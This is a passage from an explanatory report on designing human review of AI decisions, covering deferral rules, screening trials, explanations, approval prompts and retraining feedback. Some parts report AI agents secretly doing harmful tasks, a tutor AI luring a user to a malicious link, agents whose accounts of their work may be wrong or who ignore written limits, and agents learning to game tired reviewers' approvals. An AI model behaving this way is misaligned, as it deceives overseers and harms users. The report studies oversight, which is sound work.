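
Data from Xu and colleagues suggest that such a rule could use features of the case as well as confidence. In the fact-finding set, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation to get someone's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. The researchers found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards, and some are based on few examples,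 so they need testing on new cases.

A learned rule can also divide a single case between the machine and a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, and a rule selected which aspects a human reviewer should assess as well. In its simplest form, the rule favours aspects that matter a lot to the final score and that the AI's assessments leave uncertain. With 20 to 30 per cent of the human assessments, the method predicted final scores about as well as it did with all of them. Those scores were the reviewers' own, so the result shows that the method can reproduce reviewers' judgments with fewer human assessments, but not that those judgments were right.

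When a system splits a case into smaller tasks, it can leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller tasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with reading long stories but failed on every deception transcript in the comparison. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model broke the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

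### Whether to show the AI's answer on deferred cases

An office that passes a case to a person will be tempted to include the AI's existing recommendation. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. The AI got 37.7 per cent right, and people working alone got 28.4 per cent. Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and got 38.3 per cent.

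That improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

Those two rates undermine the reason for deferring, which is to get a judgment that does not repeat the AI's mistake in cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the officers in the worked example saw the AI's recommendation on the 200 uncertain applications and followed it at the same rates. They would be right on 100 of the 130 cases the AI got right and 27 of the 70 it got wrong, or 127 in all. Unaided, at 75 per cent accuracy, they would be right on 150, and the AI alone would be right on 130. The participants had two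 suggestions to choose from and much harder questions, so the rates are only a rough guide to what officers would do.

The suggestions helped in the experiment because the participants were less accurate than the AI. But the office would then have had little reason to involve them, since it would be paying for their time to get roughly the accuracy of the AI alone. If officers are more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases, seeing its answer may lead them to repeat its mistakes. Some kinds of help may be safer than a recommendation. When texts were long, the suggestions helped partly by directing readers to the relevant passage. A benefits system could similarly flag that two payslips don't match, without recommending a decision.

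### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another arrangement has the person answer first and the system respond only when it is likely to improve on that answer. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built such a system for predicting whether defendants released before trial would break their release terms. They trained it on 6,250 earlier predictions, each labelled by whether an algorithm had been more accurate than the person. They then tested it with 1,096 online participants, who made 54,800 predictions.

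The system gave advice on 37 per cent of predictions, and it correctly gave or withheld advice 74 per cent of the time. Participants who received this selective advice predicted more accurately than those who saw the algorithm's assessment every time, although both groups first made their own prediction. The selective-advice group was about as accurate as the algorithm, doing better on one measure and worse on another that penalises large errors more heavily.

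People who received advice less often also followed it more closely. Noti and Chen saw this even in a group that received advice at random, and called it a scarcity effect. Constant advice also led participants to imitate the algorithm even in their first predictions. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its assessments almost stopped predicting zero too. Without advice, people chose zero in about a tenth of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction.

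When the system gave no advice, the participant's first answer became final. The experiment did not cover the risk that an officer who uses such a system for months comes to treat the absence of advice as approval and takes less care over her first answer.

German breast screening uses a similar arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of scans as normal. It also showed a "safety net" alert when a radiologist read a scan as clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared on 2,233 scans, radiologists accepted it on 1,077, and 204 women were then diagnosed with cancer. That is about one in eight of the cancers in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have found some of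 them anyway.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled women for further tests at a similar rate. They chose scan by scan whether to use the software, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

### Separate answers instead of advice

The method that Berger and colleagues tested avoids advice altogether: a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

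hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The terms cover the ways to reach a right answer. Either the first person and the AI are both right, or only one of them is and the second person sides with that one. On the 200 deferred applications, officers who are right 75 per cent of the time would make 161 correct decisions this way, instead of 150 deciding alone, and about 85 of the files would need a second officer. Officers who are right 60 per cent of the time would make 134, slightly more than the AI alone, so this method could improve accuracy even when officers deciding alone would lower it.

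Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The method is also weaker than ordinary advice when the AI is wrong. In the ten datasets, second people rejected the AI's wrong answer 47 per cent of the time, while people given wrong advice that contradicted their own answer kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases and second people backed its right answers far more often than advised people adopted them. An office with a few very good officers should use them to settle disagreements, which arise in a minority of cases.

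### Breast-screening trials

The best evidence on dividing cases comes from screening programmes, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the Swedish trial MASAI, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The trial randomly assigned each woman's scan to this system or to two radiologists without AI.

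*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the final results after two years, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
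|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI arrangement found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and the difference in recalls could be due to chance. The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers showed that the rate was not more than 20 per cent higher, as they had set out to do, but they did not establish that it fell.

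Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, particularly among the 23 additional in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue.

MASAI also complicates the case against showing people the AI's answer, because its radiologists saw the AI's marks and the programme still did better. This may be partly because such marks are quick to check. The trial tested the marks and the division of scans together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

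A Spanish trial went further and had no radiologist read the scans the AI rated low-risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this arrangement with standard double reading on the same 31,301 women's scans. The AI arrangement cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, which exceeded the trial's limit. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* adds that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady.

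In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an AI and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists. The review advises against averaging these trials because they were designed to answer different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, modelled two ways of dividing the work between AI and radiologists. One would have cut the workload by 44 per cent and missed one cancer, and the other would have cut it by 37 per cent and missed none that routine screening found.

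Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a £10 million trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

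### Confident errors and shared errors

In the worked example, the AI is wrong on 16 of the 800 applications it decides with confidence, and no officer sees them. Having officers review all 800 might do more harm than good. An officer who corrects 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct decisions would fix about six errors but introduce about 39 new ones. Auditing a sample lets the office check that the error rate has not risen above 2 per cent, although it will not catch every error.

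The German study shows the same trade-off in cancer screening. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed all 20, but Eisemann and colleagues estimated that it would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than screening without AI, with 15 per cent fewer recalls.

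Confident errors are most worrying where someone is trying to deceive the system. In one set of transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, some AI agents were secretly carrying out a harmful task. GPT-5-mini judged about 40 per cent of these transcripts wrongly while its confidence stayed high. Calibration can't fix a score that is equally high for right and wrong answers. A skilled forger's tenancy agreements also look ordinary, so an office that sends only low-confidence cases to a person will pass them. The office should choose some files for fraud checks at random or by document type, whatever their score.

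Deferral also achieves little when the person makes the same mistake as the AI. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the human majority was right on fewer than three in ten of the questions the AI got wrong. Norwegian screening data show a similar overlap. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI gave its top risk score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, the rest would have gone to a single reader. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but to no more of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

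### When accuracy is not the only aim

A rule that maximises correct decisions may distribute errors in a way the office would not accept. In the experiment by Noti and Chen, people given selective advice rated fewer safe defendants as high-risk than people given constant advice, but rated more risky defendants as low-risk. Predictions were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants in every group. The gap was widest for the algorithm alone and among the narrowest for people without advice, who were also the least accurate.

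Deferring cases to a person can treat groups differently even if every decision is right. Applicants with regular salaries get an answer from the AI in seconds, while those with several jobs or foreign documents wait for an officer. The office should compare waiting times as well as error rates across groups. Officers who see only difficult files may also lose their sense of an ordinary one, which is a reason to give them some routine cases.

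If an agency defers cases so that applicants get a hearing, it can use the same arithmetic to work out how many correct decisions it loses. In the example with officers who are right 60 per cent of the time, giving 200 applicants a human decision means ten fewer correct decisions than leaving those cases to the AI.

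## Designing the review so that people notice errors

Once the benefits office has chosen which applications its officers will review, it has to design the review. It decides what an officer sees first, what evidence comes with the recommendation and how much work she must do to accept it. It also decides her caseload and what to reward her for. The evidence on order, explanations and effort is better than the evidence on caseload and rewards.

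### Whether the officer or the AI answers first

An officer who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may anchor on it. If she records her own answer first, a disagreement gives her a reason to recheck the file.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study led from Columbia University, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to answer either before or after seeing an AI's diagnosis. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole, and 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. Everyone answered twice, and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first gave their final answer with it hidden.

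The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a percentage point for the public and two points for the physicians. The physicians' 95 per cent confidence interval ran from nine points in one direction to five in the other, so a moderate difference is still possible.

The evidence that order matters comes from counting "deferential" participants, those who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among the public, showing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group that received written explanations from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

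That is a strong conclusion to draw from so little data. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points is about four people. The count is also a crude measure of deference. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still get two cases wrong 78 per cent of the time and be counted as deferential.

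In another trial, seeing the AI's answer first gave better results on some measures. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. All used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and revised those answers after reading its response. In both groups, the AI could point out where it and the physician disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

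Physicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary sources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The three-point gap between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16).

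In both studies, order made no significant difference to overall performance. Their other results differ, and one likely reason is how often the AI was wrong and whether the researchers looked at those cases separately. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI scored higher than the physicians and the researchers planted no errors, so relying on it usually helped. The Columbia team counted participants as deferential based only on cases where the AI was wrong.

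The benefits office could see the same pattern. Suppose officers who answer before seeing the system's recommendation correct 50 per cent of its errors but change 6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. For officers who see the recommendation first, the figures are 30 per cent and 2 per cent. If the system is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, answering first results in four fewer correct decisions than the system would make alone, while seeing the recommendation first results in 12 more. If the system is right on only 700, answering first adds 108 correct decisions and seeing the recommendation first adds 76. Answering first corrects more errors in both cases, but it leads to more correct decisions overall only with the less accurate system.

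Another reason is that the AI's second opinion was not independent. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and in 48 per cent when it went second, after reading the physician's answer. Telling the AI to disregard that answer did not always work. In the Columbia study, the AI gave the same diagnosis whatever the participant had said.

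People can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who worked alone before using an AI tended to stick to their initial list of diagnoses, and the researchers suspect that the two-stage design made this worse. Answering first may therefore protect an officer from bad advice but make her slower to take good advice.

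If the office mainly wants officers to catch errors, the system should store its recommendation before the officer answers and show it to her only afterwards. Neither answer can then influence the other. The office also gets a record of how accurate its officers are on their own. If the system is much more accurate than the officers and mistakes are easy to reverse, showing the recommendation first may be better.

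### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it also gives her reasons to agree. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared four kinds of AI output. This is how much each changed the accuracy of the public, in percentage points:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 |
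| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was plausible from the photograph. People found written explanations convincing even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

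A tool can therefore score better in a trial while making its errors harder to catch. At the rates in the table, the written explanation gives higher overall accuracy than the bare diagnosis when the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, so an office that looks only at overall accuracy would choose the written explanation.

The physicians gained most from the bare diagnosis and least from the written explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were more likely than the public to recognise the AI's mistakes. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but they made so few correct diagnoses to begin with that it could not have fallen much. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the AI more often than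 the physicians did.

The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and a fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

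Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Lists of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list still gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent of those who saw little or no explanation. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

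Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right. The acceptance rates only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were somewhat more likely to accept right diagnoses, but they accepted about 30 per cent of wrong ones, roughly the same as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80 per cent of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not.

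Explanations should help people catch errors when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. If the benefits system cites line 3 of the March payslip for an applicant's monthly income, an officer can see in seconds that it has mistaken a yearly salary for a monthly one. If it writes only that the applicant's finances "appear secure", the officer still has to read the whole file, and the sentence gives her a reason to skip it. The explanations of moles had the same weakness, because judging whether a mole looks irregular enough to be cancer takes skill that the public lacked. The results of these experiments are consistent with this claim but do not prove it, because none of them varied how hard an explanation was to check.

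### Warnings about particular cases

A system can indicate how likely its recommendation is to be right instead of explaining the recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The trial followed the same group's earlier one on errors in a chatbot's advice.

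Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. To take part, physicians needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's entry for the trial.

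Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, inserted errors had lowered scores by an estimated 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss, though this comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

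The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The result also combines sound and flawed advice in a single score, so physicians may have rejected more errors, followed more good advice, or both.

The warnings might not work as well at ordinary error rates. Suppose the three models flag 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89 per cent of the flags are justified. If only 5 per cent are wrong, just 30 per cent of the flags are justified, and staff may learn to ignore red lights. The models may also miss errors they would have made themselves, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a physician less likely to question it. A hospital should therefore test the ratings on mistakes its own system has made, as well as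 on those researchers have written.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept AI output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

In the original experiment with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait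 30 seconds for it. These were the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions if they never saw the AI's suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with cognitive forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67 per cent of answers correct compared with 72 per cent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

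An explanation that is easy to check does little good if people have no reason to check it. The explanations in this experiment listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could fairly easily have noticed that one was missing by comparing the list with the photograph. Most people who were immediately shown the suggestion still accepted it.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people trusted and liked the version of the system they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An office that chooses the design its staff prefer may therefore let more errors through. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the same design may not suit every officer. Cognitive forcing can also fail outright, as it did in a trial on heart sounds.

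The value of cognitive forcing depends on how many errors there are to catch. Suppose that recording her own answer first adds five minutes to each file and raises the officer's correction rate from 40 to 55 per cent and her false override rate from 5 to 6 per cent. Count a correction, as before, as a gain of ten hours of staff time and a spoiled decision as a loss of three. Over 1,000 applications with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, the extra corrections minus the extra spoiled decisions gain 123 hours, and recording the answers takes 83. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the extra spoiled decisions lose more time than the extra corrections gain, even before counting the five minutes per file. The office should therefore use cognitive forcing where errors are common or serious, such as on recommendations to refuse emergency housing.

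It can also choose a task that makes the officer look at the evidence. For example, before accepting a refusal based on income, she could type in the monthly figure from the payslip herself. This takes less time than deciding the whole case and, unlike ticking a box to confirm she has read the file, would catch the error with the yearly salary.

### Caseload, rewards and blame

The clinical experiments gave people more time than many workplaces would. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case, and the researchers told them to put quality before quantity. An officer who must approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little for an explanation or a warning to help much.

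The office can base the caseload on how long a proper check takes. If that is ten minutes, an officer with six hours for reviewing can check 36 files a day. When 200 arrive, asking her to glance at all of them would only give the appearance of review, so the office should decide which 36 most need her attention and deal with the rest some other way, such as by auditing a sample.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose compulsory breaks and rotating people between tasks, including between doing the same work with and without AI. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to choose reviewers who do not benefit when the AI's output is approved. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them. An office could test them by randomly giving some officers a smaller caseload and comparing how many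 errors each group catches.

Experiments give some support for rewarding accuracy. Students who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, and paying people for accuracy reduced mistakes in the welfare experiments. However, the reward has to take into account both the errors an officer misses and the correct recommendations she changes. Praising her for the number of errors she finds gives her a reason to override more often, while praising her for speed gives her a reason to accept everything. Managers could instead judge her on files where they know the right answer, counting both kinds of mistake.

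Reviewers also have an incentive to accept the AI's recommendation if they must give a written reason only when they override it. For serious decisions, the office could ask for a short reason either way.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

So far the officer has reviewed one output at a time. AI agents take many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

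The same person often both uses the agent and supervises it, so each request for approval interrupts her own work. She also has to judge each step from plans, tool calls and intermediate results that the agent produces faster than she can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who coped by assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence that users tire of approving steps comes largely from users' own accounts, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

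Developers can count how often users approve or interrupt their agents, but those counts are hard to interpret. If users approve 98 per cent of requests, the agent may be proposing sensible steps or the users may have stopped reading. Intervention counts are just as ambiguous. In *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), 160 people registered for exams on a test website. People whose system suggested or selected the exams intervened fewer times than people who did everything themselves, but the count for the manual group included ordinary edits to the form. To measure attention, developers need some requests that a careful user would refuse.

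Agents can now take on tasks so long that approving every step is impractical. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that the best of them complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to do such a task and one of them is harmful. A user who spends 20 seconds reviewing each step needs 100 minutes. If she stops 40 per cent of harmful steps and 2 per cent of harmless ones, she will block about six harmless steps and probably let the harmful one through. Many failures also do not show up in any single step. If the agent misread the eligibility rules at the start, all 300 steps may look reasonable.

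Approving each step can stop an action that is plainly dangerous by itself, such as deleting a database, but it is a poor way to check whether the finished work is right.

### Limits in advance and review of irreversible actions

Mitchell and colleagues treat the reviewer's attention as scarce and propose ways to reserve it for decisions that need judgment. Under what they call bounded autonomy, the organisation sets out in advance what the agent may do without asking. Software checks anything that does not need judgment. The agent finishes a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes, and it cannot take a consequential step until somebody has explicitly verified it. At important moments, the user may have to record her own view first or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

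Saving time is a main reason to use an agent, and the friction from these added checks might cancel that gain. The paper answers other objections, including that people will adapt and that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. But on friction, it mainly acknowledges that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

The objection is serious if a person must approve every step, but weak if there are only a few well-chosen checks. Suppose an agent completes a 27-hour task half the time, and a person has to redo the task from scratch when the agent fails. If the reviewer can always tell success from failure, the agent saves an average of 13.5 hours per task before review. A careful two-hour review of the finished work reduces the saving to 11.5 hours. Approving 300 steps at two minutes each takes ten hours and reduces it to 3.5 hours. At three minutes each, approval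 takes 15 hours, so the organisation would be better off without the agent. The savings would be smaller if the work were hard to check.

Qasemzadeh's experiment offers slight support. People with either kind of help finished faster and made fewer errors than people working manually, even though they could still change or reject what the system proposed. It was a student project with a simple task, so it is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

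Suppose ten of the agent's 300 steps are irreversible and the user has 100 minutes for approvals:

| | Approve every step | Set limits and approve irreversible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 10 |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Most likely to catch | Steps that look dangerous at a glance | Serious steps that look wrong only after checking |
| Most likely to miss | Errors that take longer to see | Harm from steps that nobody listed as irreversible |

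The office could let an agent that handles benefit renewals read the applicant's file, compare records and draft letters. It could require an officer's approval before the agent stops a payment, sends a refusal or pays out more than £200. The software should enforce these limits by withholding access, because an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction.

This arrangement is weak because someone has to foresee what could go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Steps that are individually easy to reverse can also do lasting harm together. If the agent gets 2,000 address changes wrong, the office can restore each one, but by then some tenants may have missed a letter and lost their claim. The office should therefore limit how many records the agent can change before a person reviews the batch.

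When the agent asks for approval, the findings about single recommendations still apply. The request should show the officer evidence she can check quickly, such as the payslip and the rule that led to the refusal. That evidence should come directly from the office's records, since an agent's account of its work can be wrong. For the most serious steps, she could decide what the applicant is owed before seeing the agent's figure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse, which is another reason to ask her to do this for only a few steps.

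Approving every step still makes sense for short tasks in which most steps matter, and for the first weeks with a new agent. The office can use those weeks to learn which actions the agent takes often and gets right, then let it take them without asking. After an update changes the agent, the office should require approval for those actions again until it has checked that they are still safe.

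## Intervening in a system that keeps learning

Updates to an adaptive system may come every night, and the officer's own decisions help to shape them.

An update can make the system more accurate but the final decisions less accurate. Suppose the benefits system gets 900 of 1,000 applications right, and the officer has learned to spot 40 of its 100 errors. Leaving wrong overrides aside, 940 decisions are right. An update then fixes 60 errors, including the 40 she used to catch, and introduces 40 new ones. The system now gets 920 right, but she hasn't learned to spot any of the remaining 80 errors, so the number of correct decisions falls from 940 to 920. For clinical risk models, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes considering a new version's compatibility with the old one as well as its accuracy.

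### When an override becomes a wrong label

Suppose a credit model recommends approving 1,000 loans and a loan officer refuses 200 of them, including 150 that would have been repaid. The bank will never find out that they would have been repaid, but it has to decide how to record the refusals in the data it uses to retrain the model. If it records them as bad loans, 75 per cent of those labels are wrong. If it leaves them out, the remaining labels are correct, but the model learns only from applicants the officer approved.

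The damage is greater if the refusals fall mostly on one group. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants were self-employed, and all 200 refused applicants were among them. The officer approved the other 100 self-employed applicants, and 90 of them repaid.

| How the bank treats the 200 refusals | Repayment rate the model learns for self-employed people |
|---|---|
| Stores them as bad loans | 30% |
| Drops them | 90% |
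| Knows what would have happened (impossible in practice) | 80% |

If the model learns the 30 per cent figure, it will recommend few self-employed applicants. The bank will then lend to fewer of them and see even fewer repayments that could correct the mistake. The 90 per cent figure is too high because the officer picked the safer applicants, perhaps from how they explained their accounts on the telephone. This error does little harm while she keeps screening applicants. But if the bank lets the model decide alone because it seems to do well, twice as many of these loans will fail as the bank expects.

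The refusals may still have made financial sense. If a repaid loan earns the bank £200 and a default costs it £2,000, lending to all 200 would have earned £30,000 and lost £100,000. The officer would then have been right to refuse them as a group, even though "bad loan" is a false label for three-quarters of them.

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines what anyone can observe, as in bail and child-welfare cases. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) train an algorithm on such records by giving more weight to decisions unusual for that kind of case. If officers approved a third of self-employed applicants, each approval would count three times.

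This method restores the group to its proper share of the data, but it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The bank's records do not, because the officer heard things on the telephone that nobody wrote down. Counting the 100 applicants she approved three times would still give a repayment rate of 90 per cent.

Approvals can also distort what a system learns. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat users' approvals of an AI agent's work as evidence of success, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. An agent trained on those approvals would produce more of the same, and its users would check even less. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it.

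### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

Missing outcomes can mislead the supervisor as well as the model. In a mathematical analysis, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, consider someone who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she begins with some belief about which. For each patient:

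1. She combines her own judgment with the machine's, giving the machine more weight the more she believes in it. She orders a biopsy if the patient seems likely enough to need one.
2. If she orders it, she finds out whether the patient needed it, and therefore whether the machine was right. She updates her belief about the machine using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
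3. If she does not order it, she finds out nothing and leaves her belief unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

When she is nearly sure whether she or the machine is better, she follows the one she thinks is better wherever they disagree.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the doctor correctly judges 80 per cent of the patients who need a biopsy and 80 per cent of those who don't. A better machine would judge 90 per cent of each group correctly, and a worse one 70 per cent. The hospital has the better machine, the doctor currently follows it, and 200 of her next 1,000 patients need a biopsy.

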